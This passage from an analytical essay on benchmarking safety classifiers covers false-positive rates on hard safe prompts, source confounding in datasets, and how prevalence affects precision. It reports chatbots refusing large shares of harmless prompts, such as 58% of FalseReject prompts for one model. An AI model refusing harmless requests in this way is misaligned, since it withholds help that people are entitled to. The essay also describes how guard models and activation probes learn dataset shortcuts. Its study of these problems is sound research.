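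The improvements were small, between one and five points, and BERT still missed 70% of the sexist tweets. Removing the toxic comments on these topics as well gave slightly worse results, and the score for racist tweets fell below its original level. However, a dataset maker can apply that version before paying anyone to label the comments.

These experiments changed the training data, but the same comments also affect results in a test set. If 58% of the safe test comments are about running Wikipedia, the false-positive rate mostly measures how often a classifier wrongly flags comments on that topic.

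The ordinary tweets in the study also suggest how rare hard safe texts can be. Only 0.1% of them, or roughly 50, fell under the topic that consists mainly of swear words. BERT wrongly flagged 74% of those as toxic, compared with 4% of ordinary tweets overall. Because there were so few, they added less than a tenth of a percentage point to the overall rate. Testing BERT on a few thousand random safe tweets would probably not have revealed the problem.

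### One chatbot, five refusal rates

Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran eight chatbots on five collections of hard safe prompts. Besides XSTest, OR-Bench and their own test set, they used OKTest, which has 350 prompts written by people, and PHTest, which has 3,260 generated by language models. They drew random samples of 1,000 from the larger collections. These are the refusal rates, in percent, for four of the chatbots, all of them released in 2024:

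| Chatbot | OR-Bench | XSTest | PHTest | OKTest | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.5 | 13.2 | 25.6 | 27.0 | 58.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.1 | 17.6 | 39.8 | 38.3 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.3 | 15.6 | 5.8 | 15.7 | 31.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.7 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 11.7 | 18.3 |

Two collections were both meant to contain harmless prompts that look harmful, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 8.5% of the prompts in one and 58.1% in the other. Safe sets described as "hard" can therefore differ widely in difficulty.

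How the chatbots compare also depends on the collection. On PHTest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than four times as many prompts as Llama 3.3 70B. On XSTest, it refused slightly fewer, 33 against 39 out of 250. The six-prompt difference could easily be chance, but the large difference on PHTest does not appear on XSTest.

FalseReject's refusal rates are high partly because every prompt in it had already drawn a refusal from at least one chatbot, and partly because of what counts as a refusal. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also sorted replies into three groups: outright refusals, full answers, and partial answers that avoid anything harmful but still help. A slightly earlier version of Mistral 7B gave full answers to 82.1% of the FalseReject prompts and refused only 0.5% outright, so its refusal rate is 18% if partial answers count as refusals and 0.5% if they don't. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two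 rates are 44% and 25%.

### Guards that change places

Results for guard models also depend on the safe set. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (August 2026) measured how often three guards blocked harmful and safe inputs in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, using 100 inputs of each kind. The harmful inputs came from HarmBench. The hard safe inputs came from a subset of OR-Bench that its makers had selected because language models tended to refuse them, and the "ordinary" safe inputs came from OR-Bench more generally. One of the guards, GuardReasoner-VL, can read images, so it also received the prompts as pictures of text.

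| Guard | Harmful blocked | Hard safe blocked | "Ordinary" safe blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 10% | 1% |
| GuardReasoner-VL (text) | 99% | 76% | 14% |
| GuardReasoner-VL (image) | 99% | 81% | 11% |

GuardReasoner-VL blocked between 76% and 81% of the hard safe inputs, depending on the format, and WildGuard blocked about the same share. Llama Guard 3 blocked far fewer, but it also let through 19 of the 100 harmful prompts.

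Zhang, Guan and colleagues scored each guard by subtracting the percentage of safe inputs it blocked from the percentage of harmful inputs it blocked. WildGuard scores higher than Llama Guard 3 when the safe inputs are "ordinary" (87 to 80), but much lower when they are hard (22 to 71).

If a share *h* of the safe set is hard, the mixture formula gives a score of 87 − 65*h* for WildGuard and 80 − 9*h* for Llama Guard 3. The scores are equal when *h* is one eighth, so a benchmark will rank WildGuard first if it has a smaller share of hard examples than that, and Llama Guard 3 first if it has a larger one. The exact point is uncertain, because with only 100 inputs WildGuard's 13% could plausibly be from 8% to 21%. The measure also treats a missed harmful prompt as exactly as bad as a blocked safe one, which few companies would agree with.

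The easier set is not quite ordinary either, since all OR-Bench prompts are meant to look harmful. In Min and colleagues' results, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 11 of the 805 everyday instructions in AlpacaEval (1.4%) and 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts (2.2%). They also give a combined rate of 1.8%, which is a real case of the mixture in the worked example. That rate would have been slightly different if AlpacaEval had contained more instructions.

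In PolyGuard, the difficulty of the safe texts varies with the subject. Its table of results for 19 guards gives F1 and recall, but these are enough to estimate the false-positive rate if a test set is half harmful and half safe, as Kang and colleagues intended:

false-positive rate = 2 × recall / F1 − 1 − recall

On messaging platforms, WildGuard's recall of 0.851 and F1 of 0.760 imply that it flagged about 39% of the safe texts. On finance, its recall of 0.771 and F1 of 0.865 imply that it flagged about 1%. These estimates are rough because some of the published scores are averages over several smaller sets, but averaging can't explain such a large difference. Kang and colleagues rewrote harmful texts in the same way for both subjects. Either the rewriting produced much easier safe texts for finance, or WildGuard handles finance far better.

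Deliberately hard examples also don't always produce the highest error rate. Islam and colleagues trained a guard on WildGuardMix and tested it on several other datasets. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which was designed to provoke false alarms. The rates were higher on two datasets that were not designed for that purpose: 5.2% for the safe prompts from real users in ToxicChat, and 38.5% for the safe prompts in AEGIS2.0, another dataset for training and testing guards.

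Islam and colleagues also trained versions of the guard on AEGIS2.0 and on ToxicChat, and these flagged 13.5% and 12.6% of the same AEGIS2.0 prompts. The most likely explanation is that WildGuardMix and AEGIS2.0 were labeled using different standards for what counts as harmful. If so, many of the 38.5% were flagged because of that difference, and the guard was correctly applying what it had learned from WildGuardMix. Islam and colleagues did not test this, which would require people to reread the flagged prompts.

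### Safe examples that the tested guard has already passed

A maker can also choose safe examples in a way that sets the false-positive rate in advance. Zhang, Guan and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues that tested whether tiny changes to a harmless image could make a guard flag it. Shi and colleagues started with images that the guard under test had already accepted as safe. If the guard wrongly flagged an unchanged image paired with a prompt, they generated a new prompt. The guards' false-positive rates on the unchanged images were then between 0.0% and 0.4%.

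Suppose a guard wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 safe texts. Someone removes those 50 and runs the guard again on the other 950. If the guard gives the same answers as before, its false-positive rate falls from 5% to zero, even though the guard has not improved.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues call the low rate "a property of the filtering, not of the guards". They rightly don't criticise Shi and colleagues for it, because an experiment on the effect of changing an image has to start with images that the guard accepts, or the change could not cause a rejection. But it would be a mistake to quote the 0.0% to 0.4% elsewhere as evidence that guards seldom block harmless content.

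Filtering in the opposite direction raises the false-positive rate. Keeping only the 50 flagged texts would raise it to 100%. The effect is smaller for the hard subset of OR-Bench and the prompts in FalseReject, which were selected because some language models had refused them, since other models will answer many of them. Filtering with a different guard from the one under test also has a weaker effect, which depends on how often the two guards make the same mistakes.

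### What hard safe examples are good for

The best argument for hard safe examples is that they reveal errors that are difficult to detect with ordinary text. For example, BERT's false alarms on harmless tweets full of swearing barely affected its overall false-alarm rate. Such errors can matter a great deal even when they are rare, because they repeatedly affect the same people. A nurse who asks about overdoses, or a novelist who writes about murder, may send a chatbot more hard safe prompts in a week than most people do in a year.

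The argument against hard safe examples is that they are a poor guide to how often a guard will get in the way of ordinary users. WildGuard's 78% does not mean that it would block four out of five harmless prompts on a real service. Zhang, Guan and colleagues call their hard set "a worst case and never a deployment rate". A company that chose a guard by this number alone might pick Llama Guard 3, which misses a fifth of the harmful prompts, to avoid false alarms on prompts that its users hardly ever send.

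I think both arguments are right, since they concern different questions.

Hard safe examples test whether a classifier relies on alarming words, while ordinary text helps estimate how often it will wrongly flag people's harmless writing. Pooling the results into a single false-positive rate makes it hard to measure either.

Success on one collection of hard examples may not carry over to another. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, one on 12,000 general instructions and the other on the same instructions plus 1,300 examples from FalseReject. The extra examples cut outright refusals from 43% to 1% on the FalseReject test set, and from 55% to 35% on the hard subset of OR-Bench, whose prompts come from another source. The improvement on OR-Bench is real but less than half as large, so much of what the model learned was evidently specific to the way FalseReject's prompts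 are written.

### Are the hard safe examples safe?

A false-positive rate is also accurate only if the safe examples are safe, which is less certain the closer they are to the boundary between safe and harmful. Human annotators reviewed FalseReject's test prompts and kept those that seemed sensitive but were "safely answerable when sufficient context is provided". A prompt can meet that standard without containing the context. Three invented prompts illustrate this.

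The question "How do I kill a process that won't close?" is safe by any reasonable definition. Its only alarming word, "kill", has an ordinary technical meaning. If a guard flags the question, a benchmark should count that as a mistake.

"Safe" is the better label for the question *"Which cleaning products give off poisonous gas if you mix them?"* Most people who ask it want to avoid an accident. The answer would also be of some use to a person who wanted to cause harm, but it is easy to find, since many bottles carry the warning, and a refusal would leave people at greater risk. A benchmark that defines harm to include any information about making toxic substances would still have to label the question harmful, and a guard trained on that definition would flag it.

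The right answer to "How can I read my daughter's messages without her finding out?" depends on facts that the prompt leaves out. The daughter might be eight years old and talking to a stranger, or she might be thirty. A chatbot could reasonably explain what parental controls do, ask how old she is, and decline to help with spying on an adult, so neither "safe" nor "harmful" is a good label. An earlier study by An and colleagues, whose prompts make up PHTest, put ambiguous cases in a separate category called "controversial".

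Prompts like the third can change a score considerably. Suppose a guard flags 40 of the 100 prompts in a hard safe set, and 20 of the 100 are as debatable as the one about the daughter. If the guard flags 16 of those 20, it flags 24 of the 80 clearly safe prompts. Its false-positive rate is 40% with the debatable prompts and 30% without them.

A prompt that several chatbots refuse is not necessarily debatable. On FalseReject, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused. That much agreement could mean that some of the prompts are questionable, but it could equally mean that the two chatbots are oversensitive to the same words, which is the fault that hard safe examples are supposed to expose. As with the NodeSyn queries, people would need to review the prompts blind to settle which explanation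 is right.

A chatbot can give a cautious partial answer to a debatable prompt, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues' scoring gives it credit for doing so. A guard that can only block or allow a prompt doesn't have that option. Whichever label the benchmark's maker gives the question about the daughter's messages, a guard that disagrees loses a point for a defensible decision.

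## When the source of an example reveals its label

A dataset has source confounding when the source of an example predicts its label. Benchmark makers often introduce it by taking harmful texts from one collection, such as AdvBench, and safe texts from another, such as a set of everyday instructions. The two collections differ in harmfulness, but also in length, punctuation, subject and sentence form. A classifier can use any of these differences to identify a text's collection. If each collection has only one label, identifying the collection is enough for a perfect score.

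Other fields have the same problem. Researchers who classify hospital notes call it "confounding by provenance". *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) defines this as a model learning to associate signs of where a note came from with the labels that are common there. In biology, the dataset in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) combines eight studies and has 16 gene labels. Each label came from only one study, so knowing the study removed 69% of the uncertainty about the label.

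Topic bias, such as the football words in Waseem and Hovy's tweets, can arise within a single dataset, where every example has the same source. Train-test overlap means that the same text, or a near-copy, is in both the training set and the test set, so the classifier can memorize the answer. Source confounding doesn't require repeated text, because a new prompt from AdvBench still reads like the other prompts in AdvBench. Deleting duplicates therefore fixes overlap but not source confounding.

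### A rule that knows only the source

Suppose a benchmark takes 1,000 texts from source A and 1,000 from source B. A rule assigns each text the more common label in its source, regardless of the text's content.

| Harmful in A | Harmful in B | Correct in A | Correct in B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 900 | 900 | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 500 | 500 | 50% |

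The benchmark as a whole is half harmful in every row, so its overall balance doesn't reveal the problem. For any number of sources, the rule's accuracy is:

source-only accuracy = sum over sources of (source's share of the dataset) × (share of the more common label in that source)

This number is a better baseline than 50%. In the second row, a classifier with 92% accuracy has barely beaten a rule that isn't based on harm. The rule would also be useless on texts from a third source, and a classifier that had learned it might do very badly on them.

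### Mathematics problems as safe examples

Recent papers still combine data in this way. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built detectors that learn from safe data only what a language model's internal activations normally look like, then flag anything unusual. The harmful test examples, about 314,000 for each language model, came from BeaverTails, HarmBench attacks, and ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and hateful language.

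The safe data, about 206,000 examples for each model, came from two groups of sources. The first was nine collections of mathematics problems, programming tasks, exam questions and general instructions, which supplied no harmful examples. The second was the safe items in BeaverTails and ToxiGen, together with the language model's own refusals of HarmBench attacks. Chen and colleagues fitted the detectors on 80% of this pool and used the remaining 20%, about 41,000 examples, as the safe test set. Only some of the safe test examples therefore came from the same sources as the harmful ones.

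A short calculation shows how much such a mixture can give away. Let *s* be the share of safe test examples that come from the nine collections. Suppose a detector gives those a low score and everything else the same high score. A random harmful example then beats a random safe one with probability *s* and ties with it otherwise, so:

AUC = *s* + (1 − *s*) / 2

This detector has an AUC of 0.75 if *s* is 0.5 and 0.90 if *s* is 0.8. The two detectors that Chen and colleagues propose had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94. Their description of the data lists the sources but not *s*, so it is unclear how much of that result the sources alone could produce.

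They tested one of the detectors on two new sources of safe text, sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the familiar safe examples, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the new ones, depending on the language model. On three of the six models, adding the new sources to the safe test set pushed AUC below 0.5, meaning the detector tended to rate harmful examples as more normal than safe ones. The detector was evidently reacting to unfamiliar sources as well as to harm.

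Chen and colleagues then adjusted the scores using 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new safe ones, and the false-positive rate on the new sources fell to 4.1% or less. This method is useful for anyone who can label a small sample of their own traffic. However, the examples used for the adjustment came from the same two sources as the test, so the result doesn't show how the adjusted detector would perform on a third source.

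In some datasets, the source of every example reveals its label. In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) took toxic dialogues from one dataset and safe ones from WildChat, a collection of conversations with a chatbot. For a classifier meant to detect vulnerable users, they combined emotional-support dialogues and therapy transcripts with more of WildChat. A rule that used only the source would score 100% on both datasets. A classifier could therefore separate therapy sessions from chatbot logs without detecting distress. This matters less for their study, which is about whether classifiers leak private training data, than it would for a claim about detecting distress.

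### How to make a bread

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines what probes learn from such pairs of sources. Probes are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations, and earlier work had reported near-perfect accuracy for those that detect malicious prompts. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one safe source and one harmful source, with at most 500 prompts from each.

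They began with Alpaca, a set of general instructions, as the safe source. The harmful source was either a set of evaluation prompts from BeaverTails or a dataset called ForbiddenQuestions. After testing the probes on held-out prompts from the same two sources, they tried three datasets that the probes had never seen. Two of these, HarmBench and AdvBench, contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share of harmful prompts caught. The third, Dolly, contains only safe prompts. The table gives the range of accuracy, in percent, across seven language models:

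| Harmful training source | Held-out prompts | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 99.2–100 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 | 79.2–87.6 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 0.0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 | 89.0–95.2 |

These probes did worse than guessing, since a coin toss would catch half of the harmful prompts. Sentence form may be part of the reason. Alpaca and AdvBench both consist mainly of instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe that had learned to treat instructions as safe would miss most of AdvBench. That can't be the whole explanation, since Dolly contains plenty of questions and the probes classified most of it as safe.

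Wang and colleagues next replaced the probes with Naive Bayes, a simple method that counts words and short phrases and adds up how strongly each one points to either label. Its accuracy on held-out prompts was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%, so a classifier can pass a test like this without a language model's activations. The result doesn't show that the probes used irrelevant words, though, because a word like "bomb" is good evidence of harm.

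The third experiment separated content from form. GPT-4o rewrote the harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their grammar and length. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts were then tested on this cleaned set, where accuracy is the share of prompts they classified as safe. Across four harmful sources, two safe sources and three language models, accuracy fell from at least 98.6% on the original data to between 8% and 37% on the cleaned set, meaning that the probes flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless prompts. (One caption in the paper describes these results as high accuracy, which contradicts the text and the numbers.)

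Finally, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing how they were phrased. These are the results, in percent, for probes trained with Alpaca as the safe source:

| Language model | Harmful source | Original data | Cleaned, called safe | Paraphrased, called safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
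| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

After paraphrasing, the probes classified most of the cleaned prompts as safe, so the phrasing must explain most of the difference. Any harmful content that GPT-4o had left in the cleaned prompts would have justified flagging them, but paraphrasing should have preserved that content.

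The experiment did not test paraphrased versions of the original harmful prompts, which would have shown whether the probes responded almost entirely to form or also to content. The poor results on unseen datasets suggest that the probes would have failed to flag many of these paraphrases.

Alarming words also caused false positives, with the probes flagging between 40% and 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. Wang and colleagues got similar results on cleaned data with other kinds of probe, and on unseen data with activations from other layers of the language models. But when they asked three of the models whether a prompt was malicious, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of HarmBench and 99.2% of AdvBench. The models could evidently detect harm that the probes missed. The comparison slightly favours the models, which may have been trained on these well-known prompts and were not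 tested on the cleaned ones.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

When each label has only one source, a probe can easily learn the source instead of the label. More sources might make that harder. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested probes on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, such as an email). Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and so has some commercial interest in the weaknesses of existing detectors, but the datasets are public and the code is available.

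Fomin merged two related datasets for most of the analysis, leaving 17. Six of these are entirely malicious, five are entirely safe and six are mixed. Based on the published dataset sizes and label proportions, a rule that used only a prompt's source would classify about 90% of the prompts correctly, compared with 53% for labeling every prompt safe.

Ordinary cross-validation puts prompts from every dataset in both the training and test portions. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the researcher instead trains a classifier on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset, so 17 datasets require 17 classifiers. Wiegand and colleagues' tests on abusive tweets had a similar purpose, but they trained on a single dataset each time.

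Fomin ran both evaluations on probes for four language models and calculated AUC over all the test results together:

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, one dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, but the figures in the last row give 16.9. For Llama, the share of malicious-safe pairs in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%, a 22-fold increase.

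Six of the datasets have official test sets, so for these Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a familiar dataset with accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset. The table adds the accuracy of a source-only rule, calculated from the approximate share of malicious prompts in each dataset:

| Dataset | Malicious | Source-only rule | Dataset in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
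| Mosscap | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | 0% | 100% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 60% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | 37% | 63% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 70% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Mosscap consists of attempts to extract a password, and Enron consists of company emails. A probe could have classified both almost perfectly just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin also showed that a simple classifier could identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. With the raw activations that the main probes used, accuracy was 89.1%.

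### What causes the gap?

A classifier that can recognise sources does not necessarily rely on them. Fomin looked for features that the probe used only because particular datasets were in the training data, by calculating for each feature:

retention = lowest value, over all datasets, of (feature's weight with that dataset left out) / (feature's weight with all datasets)

A feature with a retention near 1 is about equally useful whichever dataset is missing. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin classed those as shortcuts. The cutoff is arbitrary. A cutoff of 0.3 would give 7 shortcuts, and 0.7 would give 28.

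Removing these features changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. If they had caused the gap, removing them should have narrowed it. Fomin suggests that other features made up for the missing ones and does "not claim shortcuts cause the gap". It seems right not to claim this, but removing 14 of the autoencoder's 131,072 features also can't show that source information was unimportant.

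The mixed datasets are better evidence. Half of the prompts in Jayavibhav are malicious, so a probe that detected only which dataset a prompt came from would score 50%. The probe scored 94.5% when it had trained on other prompts from Jayavibhav and 69.1% when it had not. Detecting the source can't by itself explain this 25-point difference. Across five mixed datasets, the average gap in accuracy was 12.5 points. Including a sixth, BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, raises the average to 41.1. Something other than source confounding must therefore contribute to the gap, and there are several possible causes.

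A probe may do worse on a dataset left out of its training data because of topic bias or some similar pattern within a dataset, or because the new dataset brings new kinds of harm. When Fomin left out only AdvBench or only HarmBench, the probe caught about 71% of the harmful requests in the missing dataset. When both were left out, it caught about 45%. A classifier can reasonably do worse on a kind of harm it has never seen, even if it has learned no shortcuts. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, however, leaving out the whole category made a difference of only about one point.

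Label rules also differ between datasets. Deepset's attacks include prompts aimed at political bias, which another dataset maker might well label safe. A classifier that learned the other maker's rules would lose points on Deepset for applying them correctly. Islam and colleagues' guard may have lost points on AEGIS2.0 for the same reason.

Part of the gap may come from thresholds. The probe's best threshold was 0.01 on some datasets and 0.73 on another, but all the accuracy figures use 0.5.

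Fomin also tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on its training sources, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the labels, and training the classifier against a second one that predicted which dataset an example came from. The overall results ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The largest loss came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the deleted ones had evidently also carried information about harm. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset of malicious emails and fell by 34 on one of hidden instructions.

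One would expect this if source and harm are hard to separate in the data itself. When every example of password extraction comes from Mosscap, no method can use the data to separate the features of password extraction from those of Mosscap. Reweighting can't help with a dataset that has no safe examples.

A cleaner test of source confounding would keep the sources and label rules fixed and change only how often each source has each label. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) presents software for such experiments. In its results, removing the link between source and label from the training data was a strong baseline against more elaborate methods. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation serves a more practical purpose. It estimates how much worse a classifier will do on a dataset it has not seen, but it doesn't show how much of the loss is due to source confounding.

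### Finished guard models

Wang and colleagues tested probes trained on a few hundred prompts, and most of Fomin's experiments also used probes. Commercial guard models are usually much larger and trained on more varied data, so their figures may not apply to these models.

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, because they trained whole language models as classifiers. (Two of them list Trustwise, an AI safety company, as an employer.) They divided nine public datasets in two ways. In one, they mixed the datasets and split the prompts at random. In the other, they trained on four datasets and tested on the other five, including AdvBench and HarmBench.

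| Classifier | Recall, random split | Recall, new datasets | F1, random split | F1, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 95.5% | 27.0% | 0.964 | 0.424 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 97.1% | 66.5% | 0.974 | 0.795 |

Training a language model helped a lot, but the model still missed a third of the harmful prompts from new datasets. Again, the datasets differ in more than source. Those used for training contain many elaborate jailbreaks, while AdvBench and HarmBench mostly contain plain requests. The F1 scores are also hard to interpret, because the test set had 3,196 harmful prompts and only 100 safe ones, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.985.

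The same experiment shows how overlap can hide the problem. Majhi and colleagues also tested the version of Gemma trained on the random split against the five "new" datasets, and its F1 was 0.997. The random split had put 70% of all the prompts in the training set, so Gemma had probably already seen most of the prompts in this test.

Results for finished products are mixed. Fomin found that Llama Guard caught 97.4% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain the kind of harm it was trained to detect. The probe, trained without the benchmark it was tested on, caught about 70%. On jailbreaks, Llama Guard caught only 28.9%, while the probe caught 71.2%.

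A detector can score badly on a new dataset because it wasn't designed to find what the dataset contains, and this is easily mistaken for evidence of memorisation. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector made by the company ProtectAI had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on another called JBB-Behaviors, and treats this as a sign of memorisation. But the detector is designed to find prompt injections, and JBB-Behaviors tests ordinary harmful requests, so that mismatch may explain the low score. In Fomin's comparison, the same detector caught all of the password-extraction attempts and none of the harmful requests.

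*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten guard models and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on newly written prompts. It suggests that public test prompts may have been in the guards' training data, but the new prompts could also have been harder. These explanations are difficult to tell apart without the training data.

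There is more direct evidence that finished guards can learn patterns that come from how a dataset was assembled. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that guards can learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, even when the reply contains harmful content.

Source confounding therefore probably affects some guard models, but results for probes don't show how large that effect is. An outside researcher can't run a leave-one-dataset-out evaluation on a finished guard, because that requires retraining it. The best substitute is to test the guard on datasets made after its release and report results separately for each source and each kind of harm.

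### Checks before release

Most of these problems are much easier to find while a dataset is still under construction. A maker can start by training a simple classifier to name the source of each text, as Fomin recommends. High accuracy is a warning only if the sources also differ in their share of harmful examples, so the maker should calculate the source-only accuracy too. Suppose two equal sources are 90% and 10% harmful, and the classifier identifies the source of 96% of texts. If its mistakes are unrelated to the labels, using its answers to guess the labels would give:

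0.96 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.868

A program that has learned nothing about harm can then predict about 87% of the labels correctly. If half the examples from each source were harmful, the same classifier would reveal nothing about the labels.

A word-count baseline takes a few minutes to run on an ordinary computer. If it scores 97% and a large guard model scores 98%, the benchmark shows little about what the guard can do beyond recognising vocabulary. The maker should also read the most predictive words, since "bomb" is plausibly related to harm, while "football" probably reflects the source of the examples. Training the baseline without one source and testing it on that source is even more informative, because words about harm should still predict the label there.

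Matched pairs test whether a classifier responds to content or form. Each pair has a harmful and a harmless text with the same sentence structure and as many of the same words as possible, such as a request for instructions to make a bomb and one for instructions to make bread. A classifier that looks only at form gives both texts the same label, so its accuracy is 50%, but it never gets both texts in a pair right. The share of pairs in which both texts are labeled correctly is the better score to report, because 50% accuracy may not look like a failure in a table of results. Some pairs should imitate the harmful source and others the safe source, because a classifier may also label anything that looks like an Alpaca instruction as safe. People should check automatically rewritten texts, which can be nonsensical or still harmful.

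The most effective precaution is to collect both harmful and safe examples from every source, in roughly equal proportions. For prompts that people write by hand, the same writers can produce both kinds under similar instructions. For generated prompts, the dataset's maker can use the same language model for both. When the data already exists, the maker can discard examples until the proportions match, but this can remove most of the data. For example, if two sources have 1,000 texts each, and one is 90% harmful and the other 10%, each source has only 100 examples of its rarer label. Keeping those and 100 of the other label from each source leaves 400 of the 2,000 texts. If a source has only one label, the maker must write the missing examples or leave the source out.

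Balancing the labels within each source doesn't remove topic bias. The Jayavibhav dataset has almost equal numbers of malicious and safe prompts, yet accuracy on it fell by 25 points when it was left out of the training data. Dataset makers should therefore still run the word-count baseline within each balanced source.

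## The proportion of harmful examples

Prevalence is the share of texts that are harmful. A benchmark's maker chooses its prevalence, while the prevalence in a website's or chatbot's traffic depends on the users. In a benchmark with balanced labels, half the texts are harmful, but hardly any real service has a prevalence that high. The two often differ by a factor of 50 or more, which greatly changes some scores.

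### From recall to precision

Suppose *N* texts reach a classifier and a share *p* of them is harmful. If its recall is *r*, it catches *r* × *pN* harmful texts. If its false-positive rate is *f*, it also flags *f* × (1 − *p*)*N* safe ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here are the results for a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 that reads 10,000 texts:

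| Prevalence | Harmful texts caught | Safe texts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The classifier is equally good in every row. It just has fewer harmful texts to catch and more safe ones to flag by mistake.

The ratio *r* / *f* simplifies the calculation. Here it is 18, so the classifier is 18 times as likely to flag a harmful text as a safe one. At 1% prevalence there are 99 safe texts for each harmful one, so the classifier makes 18 correct flags for every 99 wrong ones, which gives a precision of 18 / 117, or about 0.15. To reach a precision of 0.90 with the same recall, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a fiftieth of its current rate.

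A precision figure from one dataset can therefore be badly wrong for another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports results for one detector on three pools of data. The detector's average precision was 0.955 on the two pools where 100% and 82% of the items were true cases, but 0.183 on the third, where only 10.5% were. The formula predicts 0.177 for the third pool. The detector's false-positive rate was very high, at 36%, but the first two pools had few or no negative items to reveal it.

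### Scores that don't depend on prevalence

Recall depends only on the harmful examples and the false-positive rate only on the safe ones. AUC compares the scores of harmful and safe examples in pairs, one of each. Adding more safe examples of the same kind therefore leaves all three unchanged, apart from random variation. Precision, F1 and accuracy combine the two classes, so their values change when safe examples are added.

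The proportion of harmful examples can also change how classifiers rank by F1. It doesn't change their order by precision, because the classifier with the higher *r* / *f* always has the higher precision. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, concludes that the order of the tools carries over to any prevalence, which holds for precision but not for F1. Suppose guard A has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, while guard B has 0.75 and 0.01. At 50% prevalence, A has the higher F1, 0.93 to 0.85. At 1%, B has the higher F1, 0.55 to 0.16.

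*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a similar result for two detectors of AI-generated images. When 1% of the images are fake, one detector has a precision of 0.57 and the other, which combines several detectors, has a precision of 0.13. These figures imply that the combination catches only about 6% more fakes but raises 9.4 times as many false alarms.

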